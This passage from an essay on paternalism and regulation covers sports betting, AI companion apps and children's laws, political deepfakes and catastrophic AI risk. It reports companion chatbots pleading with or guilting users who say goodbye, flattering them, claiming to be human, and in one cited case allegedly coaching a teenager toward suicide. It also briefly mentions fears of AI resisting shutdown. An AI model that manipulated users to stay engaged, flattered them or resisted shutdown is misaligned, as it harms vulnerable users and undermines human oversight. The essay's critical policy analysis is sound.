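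Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio's *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* uses credit reports for roughly 7 million people. Legal betting of any kind lowered the average credit score by 0.7 points, but adding online betting where people could already bet in person lowered it by about 12. The 2024 draft also found that bankruptcies rose by as much as 25% to 30% within four years, according to Front Office Sports, and this appears to be Lehman's figure. A version quoted by Daily Citizen puts the rise at about 25%, or one more bankruptcy per 10,000 people. That implies a usual rate of about four per 10,000, so the increase is proportionally large, but very few people go bankrupt either way.

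*Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (Jacob Goss and Daniel Mangrum, Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) reports that legalising sports betting raised the share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt by about 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 10.7%. Only about 3% of people took up betting as a result. If all the new debt trouble fell on them, their rate would have risen by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling.

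That last figure depends heavily on the 3%. Baker and colleagues found that about 14% of households in their sample bet once it was legal. If 14% of people were affected, the same 0.3 points would mean a rise of about two points among them. A similar calculation casts doubt on the 12-point fall in credit scores. If only 14% of people bet and nobody else's score changed, bettors' scores would have to fall by an average of 86 points. If only 3% bet, the average fall would have to be 400 points on a scale from 300 to 850. The New York study found that the median score fell by one point, according to *NY Fed Report Shows Dire Consequences Of Legal Sports Betting*. A median can hide severe losses among a few people, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the larger estimate needs caution.

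Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026) estimate in *Wagering the Bread Money* that legalisation in nine states left another 284,000 households without enough to eat, though they describe the calculation as rough.

Together, the studies make it very likely that legal online betting damaged some people's finances, especially those of people with little to spare. They do not show how many of the damaging bets were voluntary, and the two studies of credit reports do not identify who gambled. None of the estimates includes the enjoyment of people who bet within their means. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) notes that supporters of legal betting count entertainment among its main benefits. The studies also measure what happened when states lifted a ban. Reimposing one would not simply reverse the effects, because millions of people now have the habit and know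 where to look for a bet.

### Between a ban and freedom

Some governments have banned products of this kind. Belgium banned loot boxes (paid random prizes in video games), and India banned online games played for money. Legislators also have several options between a ban and an open market.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stake limit | Caps the size of a single bet | People can place many small bets |
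| Loss limit | Caps what a person can lose in a month or year | People can open accounts with several companies |
| Self-exclusion | People ask companies to refuse their bets for a set time | It helps only those who sign up |
| Cooling-off period | Makes people wait before they bet again or raise a limit | A short wait may only postpone the bet |
| Advertising limit | Restricts advertisements, bonuses and free bets | Regular bettors already have the app |
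| Tax | Makes betting dearer or less profitable | The state comes to depend on people's losses |

Self-exclusion is barely paternalistic, because the gambler asks to be barred. It lets people who are thinking clearly now limit what they can do later, but it fails if another company will take the bet. Advertising limits follow directly from Mill's argument against the gambling house keeper, since they leave people free to bet but reduce the pressure from those who profit.

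Mill objected to taxes meant only to discourage use, because they amount to a ban for anyone who can no longer afford the product. But governments have to tax something, and he thought it sensible to choose goods that are harmful in excess. Leitzel would accept a tax meant to discourage use if it were not too heavy for rational users. Betting taxes brought American states nearly $3 billion in 2024, according to Goss and Mangrum, so a state that wants people to lose less money on bets will also have to accept less revenue.

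A loss limit is the most promising of these measures if a small share of users bears most of the losses. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 bettors, 900 lose $100 each in a year, 80 lose $1,000 each and 20 lose $20,000 each. Those last 20 account for $400,000 of the group's $570,000 in losses, or 70%.

A ban that everyone obeyed would prevent all $570,000 of losses, but $170,000 of that comes from the other 980 people, most of whom were probably content to spend it. An annual loss limit of $2,000 would cut the heaviest bettors' losses from $400,000 to $40,000 without affecting those 980.

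Some people would get round either rule. Suppose five of the 20 heaviest bettors move to an illegal site and lose as much as before. Under the ban, the group still loses $100,000. Under the limit, it loses $130,000, because the other 15 can each lose $2,000 legally. The ban therefore prevents another $30,000 of heavy losses, but it takes away a pastime from 980 people. Spread over those people, $30,000 is about $31 each, so the limit is the better rule if a year of betting is worth more than that to them, beyond what they lose. For someone who thinks a dollar lost by a desperate person matters three times as much, the threshold is about $92.

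If the limit applied to each company separately, a person with accounts at five companies could lose $10,000 a year within the rules. If all 20 did so, their losses would fall only by half. A limit of $2,000 is also too high for someone behind on the rent and needlessly low for a millionaire. The millionaire could apply for a higher limit, wait a month and prove that he can afford it, much as Feinberg's patient can satisfy a panel that his strange choice is really his own. Setting a lower limit for poorer people would require companies to look into everyone's finances, which many bettors would resent.

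A loss limit may also be hard to keep in place. Iowa limited losses when it allowed riverboat gambling in 1991, but the limits were gone by 1994, according to the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling. In the example, a $2,000 limit that everyone obeyed would cost betting companies 63% of what they take from their customers, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against it.

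## Companion apps, children and emotional dependence

A companion app is a chatbot service designed for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. Its provider, like a betting firm, may profit when a customer can't stop. But company, unlike betting, is something people need. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be meeting that need or avoiding better ways to meet it.

Many people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for company. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). In a June 2026 study by the research organisation RAND, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The surveys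 covered different ages, but the gap suggests that many teenagers who try a companion do not turn to it when they are upset.

### How the apps work and make money

A companion app runs on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to continue a conversation. The company, or sometimes the user, writes a description of a character, such as a shy musician who is fond of the user. Whenever the user sends a message, the app gives the model this description, the recent conversation and some notes from earlier chats, and the model writes the character's reply. The notes allow the character to ask about things the user mentioned in earlier chats, such as a sick cat.

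Companion app companies earn money mainly from subscriptions, and some also sell virtual gifts or advertising. Advertising brings in more when users stay longer. Subscribers pay the same however long they talk, but they are less likely to cancel if they feel attached. New York State warns that companions "are designed to keep users engaged", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

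Some characters claim to be human or to have feelings. Most adults know not to believe this, but a lonely 12-year-old may think that a character will suffer if she leaves. Some apps send pleading messages to users who say goodbye, which puts pressure on people just as they have decided to stop. Sexual role-play with an adult user resembles interactive erotic fiction, but with a child it resembles conduct for which an adult would go to prison.

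Memory and agreement are harder to judge, because they also help make a companion useful. A character that remembers a man's divorce can give him better advice about it. But he also loses more by leaving, and the company holds a record of things he may have told nobody else. Constant agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Agreement comforts a man who has had a bad day, but it can seriously harm him if he wrongly believes that his neighbours are plotting against him.

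### What the experiments show

Companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues had people chat with a companion for 15 minutes. The chat reduced their loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. A week is too short to show whether people who find relief this way make fewer friends.

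In the largest long experiment, Fang and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice, and talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. On average, participants ended the experiment slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The differences between the groups were small. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show that the chatbot caused either change.

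The clearer pattern was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much time each participant spent with it. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, heavy use may make people lonelier, and both could be true of the same person. Asking a randomly chosen half of heavy users to cut down would help separate these explanations.

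The evidence of causation is better for one design feature, the way an app responds when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. About four times in ten, the app answered with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. They then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactics increased activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People presumably send few messages after a goodbye otherwise, so the extra time may have been short. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to give up the app.

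For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected two weeks of diaries from 24 adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, and then interviewed them. Twenty-two reported that a conversation had replaced difficult feelings with better ones. Half worried about sycophancy, addiction or isolation, and 11 described growing habits or feelings of closeness. One said that after six months the conversations started more or less automatically. The study excluded people taking mental health medication, so it probably missed many of the most vulnerable users.

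All of these studies recruited adults, so legislators who want to protect children have to reason from evidence about adults, what is known about childhood, and individual tragedies.

### New York's list of unsafe features

A ban is easier to justify when it protects children, as Mill's exception for them implies, and the harm to them can be fatal. California named its 2026 chatbot law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* says he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". One death cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. But by Feinberg's maxims, even a small chance of a child's death justifies forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm, because nobody loses anything of value.

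New York's legislature went much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans companies from providing minors with any of twelve kinds of feature. The table summarizes them from New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026).

| Concern | Features the law calls unsafe |
|---|---|
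| Pretence | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature |
| Emotional influence | Personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about the user's emotions; putting engagement before safety |
| Memory | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before |
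| Dangerous content | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit material |
| Future additions | Any other feature that simulates companionship, or deceives minors, and that the attorney general adds by regulation |

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. More than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026).

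The law covers companion apps and any other generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Tech:NYC, an industry group, warned that this broad definition could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, according to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* said an earlier draft would effectively ban minors from using essential tools.

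As written, the law still lets minors use a chatbot if the company has removed the twelve features, and it exempts research or technical tools that cannot discuss anything else. But a developer cannot fully predict what a general chatbot will say, and sooner or later it will tell a pupil that her essay is brilliant. The law does not define a violation, and if every flattering reply counted as one, 40 of them could cost the company $1 million. Some companies may therefore find it safer to turn minors away.

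The breadth of the list also creates odd results. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has dyslexia, it is not allowed to use that information on Tuesday to explain her homework more clearly. More seriously, if she writes on Monday that she wants to die, the wording appears to stop the chatbot from taking this into account the next day. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

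The bans on sexual material, encouraging self-harm, demanding secrecy and posing as a human friend are clearly justified. The bans on flattery, opinions and questions about emotions cover too much harmless conversation. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and should use them to define these terms before companies have to guess.

### California's risk assessments and time limits

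California began with much lighter rules. Its 2025 law, SB 243, required companies to tell users that they were talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. It also required companies to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) explains. These measures addressed users who were unaware they were talking to AI and users in an emergency, but did little about children's emotional attachment to a character.

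The 2026 law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, replaces the duties towards known minors with a longer set. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, a company must assess its risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. According to the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, including expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance for emotional support and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

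| | California, 2025 | New York, 2026 | California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Disclosure and a suicide protocol | Bans on twelve kinds of feature | Risk assessment, safe default settings and audits |
| If a safeguard fails | A company with a proper protocol may still comply | Providing the feature is itself unlawful | A company that took reasonable measures may still comply |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional, plus damages to injured children |
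| Main duties begin | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

California's standard suits this technology better because no safeguard can prevent every bad reply. It also treats memory more sensibly. Companies must switch it off for children by default but may keep information they need to protect a child's safety.

Other default settings turn off notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change them. The daily limit covers all the chatbots one company controls, so a teenager with accounts at three companies could still talk for six hours a day.

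If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Once it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent if practicable.

Independent audits start in 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small firms an expensive procedure, but it also lets many apps built specifically for friendship and romance avoid outside checks until then.

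### Should children be allowed to use companions at all?

Some legislators would rather bar minors from companion chatbots altogether, as the GUARD Act in Congress would. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from anyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Newsom feared that the bill might amount to a complete ban, since no company can guarantee that every reply will be safe. But in 2026 he signed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon.

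A ban on access is simpler than a list of forbidden features because officials would not have to decide whether a compliment was excessive. It makes sense for apps that sell sexual or romantic role-play, since they would have little to offer without those features. A moratorium on talking toys is also reasonable, because small children are unlikely to understand what a talking bear is and the moratorium expires unless legislators renew it. A ban is harder to justify for general chatbots because it would also take away help with algebra and job applications.

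The strongest objection to any of these rules concerns children who have nobody else to talk to. A gay 15-year-old whose parents despise gay people may find that a chatbot is the only safe listener. California's law partly accounts for this by waiving the duty to notify parents of an imminent threat when notice would put the child at risk of serious harm. New York's law allows a chatbot to respond when a teenager raises his feelings and to refer him to a counsellor or helpline, but not to act as his friend, which will be a real loss for some teenagers. The adult experiments suggest that companions relieve loneliness in the short term, so supporters of the law should not assume that teenagers lose nothing. Supporters can fairly reply that companies ought to show a product is safe before offering it to frightened teenagers, and that no experiment described here has tested companions on teenagers.

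Age checks also burden adults. Under New York's law, a company must establish that a user is an adult before providing any of the twelve features, and it may not rely on the user's word, although it may take a user's word that she is a minor. People confide in chatbots, so a leak linking names to conversations could be more damaging than a leaked list of pornography viewers. The law requires companies to delete information from age checks immediately and to offer at least one method that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

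California reduces the problem further by having phones and app stores tell an app only the user's age bracket. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* notes that users need not provide photo identification. A company may also skip the check and give every user the protections meant for children. American courts may still object, since the Texas ruling covered only pornography.

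### Character.AI and the suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits changed Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, before either state passed its 2026 law. The app lets people talk to fictional characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. In late 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with characters. Soon afterwards, the company and Google settled several suits about minors, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

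Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

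Liability and public pressure therefore ended minors' access to a product without a ban, but only after children had died. A bankrupt company may also have little money to pay the next family that sues. The sale showed that people who confide in a companion app cannot know who will own their conversations in two years, a risk few users are likely to have considered.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, Levy reports. Such suits can force a company to change its product without a new statute. Earlier that year, Meta agreed to pay California and 28 other states up to $18 billion and to strengthen its child safety measures, after the states accused it of designing features to addict children, according to the Associated Press. Consumer protection law is well suited to cases of deception,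 but less so to an app that some users can't stop using even though the company describes it honestly.

### Can a dependent adult choose freely?

Dependence on a companion app can mean that a person would miss it badly, as people miss a friend or a dog. It can also mean that they keep using it after deciding, with a clear head, to stop.

In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users described something like grief. Their grief shows that the attachment was real, but people become attached to almost everything they value, so it doesn't show that the attachment was involuntary.

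If the man has lost control, however, and has tried several times to cut down and failed, or stays up until four on work nights and regrets it each morning, his use is much less voluntary by Feinberg's standard. Soft paternalism then allows the state to help him. In the study by Volpato and colleagues, 21 of the 24 participants stressed that they controlled their conversations. That is some reason to believe most of them, but people who have lost control of a habit often say the same.

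A ban on AI companions for adults would protect people who have lost control of their use, but it would also take companions away from people who have not. It is harder to justify than a ban on betting apps, which lets bettors keep their money, because it may leave lonely people with nobody to talk to. Researchers have also not established that companions make heavy users lonelier. Determined users could get around a ban by running a companion at home on an open-weight model.

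A duty not to manipulate users has a much stronger basis. An app that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye is working against a choice they have just made. In the experiments, such messages kept people talking without giving them more enjoyment, so users would lose very little from a ban. It would also be unusually easy to enforce. A regulator could repeat the study of farewells by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times and counting the replies that pressure the user to stay. The EU's existing ban on manipulative techniques probably does not cover most of these messages, because ten wasted minutes do not amount to the significant harm that the ban requires.

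Such a rule needs an exception for adults who want a dramatic character. A woman who asks the app to play a jealous pirate captain has agreed to some pleading when she logs off. The app could let her switch the pleading on in the settings, and she should be able to switch it off just as easily.

Disclosure is even cheaper and makes users' choices better informed, but it is likely to have little effect on attachment. A participant in Volpato and colleagues' study knew that the chatbot had no face, body or real emotions, and still described it as perhaps a best friend. People also need to know less obvious facts, such as who can read their conversations and what happens to the character if the company closes.

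### Stigma and secrecy

Some adults who use chatbots for emotional support already face disapproval. Thirteen of the 24 people Volpato and colleagues interviewed described stigma or conflict with others over it. One had come to share other people's opinion and felt stupid for talking to a machine about feelings. Another thought people judged harshly without understanding why someone would turn to a chatbot.

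Disapproval could protect some people. A student with plenty of friends might spend fewer evenings with a chatbot if they teased him about it, and he would lose little by cutting back. But 17 of the participants said they had chosen a chatbot partly because it would not judge them or pass on what they told it. Someone who uses a chatbot to escape judgement is likely to hide it if people judge them for using one. The loneliest users have few friends whose good opinion they could lose, and ridicule gives them another reason to avoid people.

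Twenty-four interviews are too few to settle whether stigma reduces use or hides it. But secrecy is a serious danger, because friends and relatives who know about the conversations are best placed to notice that a chatbot is encouraging a delusion or a plan for suicide. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul read at the signing from a letter by a mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to harm himself.

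Under Mill's distinction between advice and punishment, a sister may tell her brother that his chatbot agrees with him too much, but she should not publicly ridicule him. Contempt is better aimed at companies that program a character to beg users not to leave, because they can change the program and, unlike the brother, do not need someone to confide in.

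## Cumulative, uncertain and irreversible harms

Feinberg's definition of harm works best when there is one wrongdoer and one victim, as when a girl's classmate makes a fake nude of her. She can name the person who wronged her and say what she lost. Other harms have no such clear culprit or victim, so they need separate treatment. Ten thousand people may each post one misleading clip of a politician, and perhaps no single clip changes an election. A company may release an AI model that will very probably do no damage but could conceivably kill millions of people.

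### Harm that no single person causes

Cumulative harm arises only when many people do something that would be harmless or trivial if one person did it. The standard example is pollution, which Feinberg discussed in *Harm to Others*.

Suppose 5,000 households beside a river each pour away half a kilogram of a cleaning chemical a year. The river can absorb 1,000 kilograms before its fish die, but it receives 2,500. The fish die, and the local fishery loses $2 million, or $400 per household. If any one household had stopped, the river would still have received 2,499.5 kilograms and the fish would still have died.

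A law that punished only acts that do harm by themselves would punish nobody here. A complete ban on the chemical would save the fish, but it would also stop the first 1,000 kilograms, which do no damage. Feinberg thought the legislature had to decide how much pollution to allow and then divide that amount, taking into account the value of each polluting activity. A limit of 200 grams per household keeps the total to 1,000 kilograms. A household that pours away 500 grams does wrong even if its extra 300 grams kill no fish, because it takes more than its share of an allowance that protects everyone. The wrong depends on the rule, so people who polluted before it existed may not deserve punishment.

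This reasoning can justify forbidding individually harmless acts, but only if officials can measure the total, know roughly where the damage begins and divide the permitted amount fairly. AI's effects on society rarely meet those conditions. For example, nobody has a test for public trust comparable to a chemist's test for a chemical in a river. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) point out in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that AI's effects are spread widely and unevenly, and that it is hard to separate them from the effects of other technologies or social changes.

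### Do political deepfakes mislead voters?

A political deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered recording of a politician or election official doing or saying something that never happened. Critics fear that voters will believe the fakes. They also fear that voters who know about fakes will stop believing real recordings, so that a politician recorded doing something wrong can escape blame by calling the recording a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

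Either kind of damage could accumulate. If 200 fakes each took 50 votes from a candidate, no single fake would decide a race with a margin of 5,000, but together they would take 10,000. In practice, some fakes would probably hurt the other side too, so part of the effect would cancel out.

Researchers who studied the 2024 elections found much less damage than many had predicted. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made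 up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

A count of viral fakes misses those that people send each other privately, and it is a poor measure of a slow loss of trust. The tools have also improved greatly since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about later elections.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may now offer less protection against such false denials.

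### Why California's election laws failed

California passed two laws against election deepfakes in 2024. One of them, AB 2839, applied to people who posted the fakes. It covered realistic fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or their chances of winning, and fakes about officials, ballots or voting machines that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result. Almost anyone who received such a fake could sue anyone who posted or reposted it. Courts could order people to take fakes down, so the law worked as a ban, like the Indianapolis ordinance on pornography.

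Christopher Kohls challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* after making a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI copy of her voice. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert joined him. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for all three. His reasons are in the court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

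Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, and had softer rules for candidates and broadcasters than for ordinary people. He agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes put them at risk. He gave the example of robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

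But Mendez held that California had not chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. Politicians can already sue for defamation, and other people can respond to a fake by exposing it, which is called counter-speech. California's expert testified that deepfakes stay in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to the chatbot Grok and to Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts. Mendez concluded that California had offered no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail.

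He also objected that AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and let people who had lost nothing sue. Fraud, by contrast, requires a person who relied on a lie and lost something by it, and only the person defamed can sue for defamation.

The exception for satire did not save the law, because satirists had to add a disclaimer that in many cases would have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A fake in which a candidate calls for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate's chances. The state's lawyer took no position when Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris parody.

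Mendez was right about this law. But cumulative harm can never meet his demand for concrete harm, because no single act causes the injury. American free speech law therefore largely rules out treating political lies like pollution, and for good reason. Officials who decide how much deception about politicians to allow are also deciding how people may criticise them, and that criticism can affect whether they keep their jobs. Officials who limit river pollution don't have this conflict of interest. Mendez's confidence in counter-speech is less well founded. A correction may work well over a month, but it can do little about a fake that appears the evening before the vote.

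The second law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, failed for a different reason. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez held that it overrides AB 2655, so he left open whether the state law also violated free speech. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against services such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, under the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). The agreement ends if an appeals court overturns his ruling.

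Neither ruling binds courts in other states. Even in California, the order on AB 2839 protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement by officials, although anyone else who faces a claim can cite the judge's reasoning. Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes in the period before an election. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend that law. The judge thought it did not threaten Kohls, because he labelled his videos as parody, and that a state legislator who had joined the case had waited too long to sue. The refusal did not rest on a finding that the law was compatible with free speech. X challenged the Minnesota law separately that April.

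### Labels, lies about voting and voice fraud

The European Union relies on labels. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that supply image, audio or video generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A business, political party or other organisation that publishes a deepfake must identify it as one. If the work is obviously satirical or artistic, the publisher need only do so in a way that does not spoil the work, which avoids much of the trouble with California's disclaimer.

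A label restricts speech much less than a ban does, because viewers still see the video. But labelling will do little about the worst offenders. A foreign intelligence service will not label its fakes, and the duty to disclose does not cover someone who posts a fake in a purely personal capacity. Viewers who are used to labels may also be more likely to trust a fake without one. Labelling therefore works best for political parties and campaign groups, which have reputations to protect and are easy for regulators to find.

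A ban is easier to defend when the lie concerns how to vote. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to demonstrably false claims about the time, place or manner of voting, or to falsehoods that actually interfere with voters. A recording in which an election official gives the wrong election date is not a political opinion, and a voter who believes it loses a vote. Existing rules cover some of these cases. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million under its caller ID rules, although a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

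Fraud by voice clone is an even simpler case. A swindler who imitates a grandson on the phone takes money from an identifiable victim by deception, which was a crime long before voice cloning. A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, would forbid using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks such bills. It would also require people who make calls with a human-sounding AI to disclose this. Swindlers usually escape punishment because the police cannot find them, and a second law against fraud will not change that. The disclosure rule would add more than the ban, because it would apply before anybody lost money.

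### A small chance of a vast loss

People disagree about harms from the most advanced AI that have not happened and may never happen. Some researchers fear that a future system will help terrorists make a deadly virus, or will act against people and resist being shut down. Others consider such a disaster extremely unlikely. Feinberg's maxims allow a ban on conduct that is unlikely to cause harm if the harm would be grave enough. The usual way to make this precise is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size, which gives the expected loss.

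Suppose a new model would save 50,000 lives a year by improving medicine, and a year of extra testing would delay this benefit. Suppose also that the worst disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive. On average, the delay would save more than the 50,000 lives it loses if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 160,000 (50,000 divided by 8 billion). Someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely can therefore still support the delay.

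The case for delay is even stronger because extinction is irreversible. People who die waiting for a medicine are lost permanently, but a government that has been too cautious can notice its mistake and lift the restriction. After extinction, nobody could correct the mistake, and everyone who might have lived later would be lost too.

Companies have too little reason to consider such risks. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who has written about rare AI disasters, argues that developers are under pressure to outpace competitors and do not bear the costs their products impose on society. The threat of lawsuits cannot fully correct this, because no company could pay for a disaster on this scale. Kolt wants regulators who weigh costs and benefits to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

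The result of this calculation depends on the probability used. If a year of testing lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000, it saves 8 million lives on average. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100 million, it saves 80, and the delay does far more harm than good. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there is no such record for the end of civilisation. People can also assign a tiny probability to almost any disaster they imagine, and if the loss is large enough, that probability will seem decisive.

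### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody knows the odds of harm. In its mild form, it holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify failing to act against a serious threat. Few people dispute the mild form, but it does not tell a government which action to take. In its strong form, the principle requires people who want to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

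The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because bans also carry risks. A ban on advanced AI might delay a cure for cancer, drive developers to countries with weaker rules, or leave the technology to governments that would use it against their own citizens. If the ban raised the chance of disaster in one of these ways, the calculation used to justify it would become a reason to reject it.

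The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered this kind of objection by limiting the principle. He argued in 2006 that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when several conditions all hold. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the options they reject must have outcomes that nobody could accept. The feared disaster must also be a realistic possibility, which excludes most imaginable disasters.

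Advanced AI clearly meets the condition about probabilities. It is hard to deny that it also meets the condition about realism, because some of the engineers who build these systems fear the danger that others dismiss as science fiction. The condition about gains is the most doubtful. A healthy person in a rich country may care little whether a more capable model arrives this year or in five years, but a patient with an incurable disease may care a great deal.

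Gardiner's version therefore supports a short delay better than a permanent ban, because a short delay mostly postpones the technology's benefits rather than forfeiting them. It also favours restrictions that produce information. For example, a test may show whether a model will help someone make a virus, and regulators can then base their next decision on evidence.

### Approval before release

A law can forbid companies from releasing a powerful model until someone has checked it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills of roughly this kind in the US Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The table adds a fourth proposal, which would forbid one kind of AI altogether.

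| Proposal | Main restriction | Who would check models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | Independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
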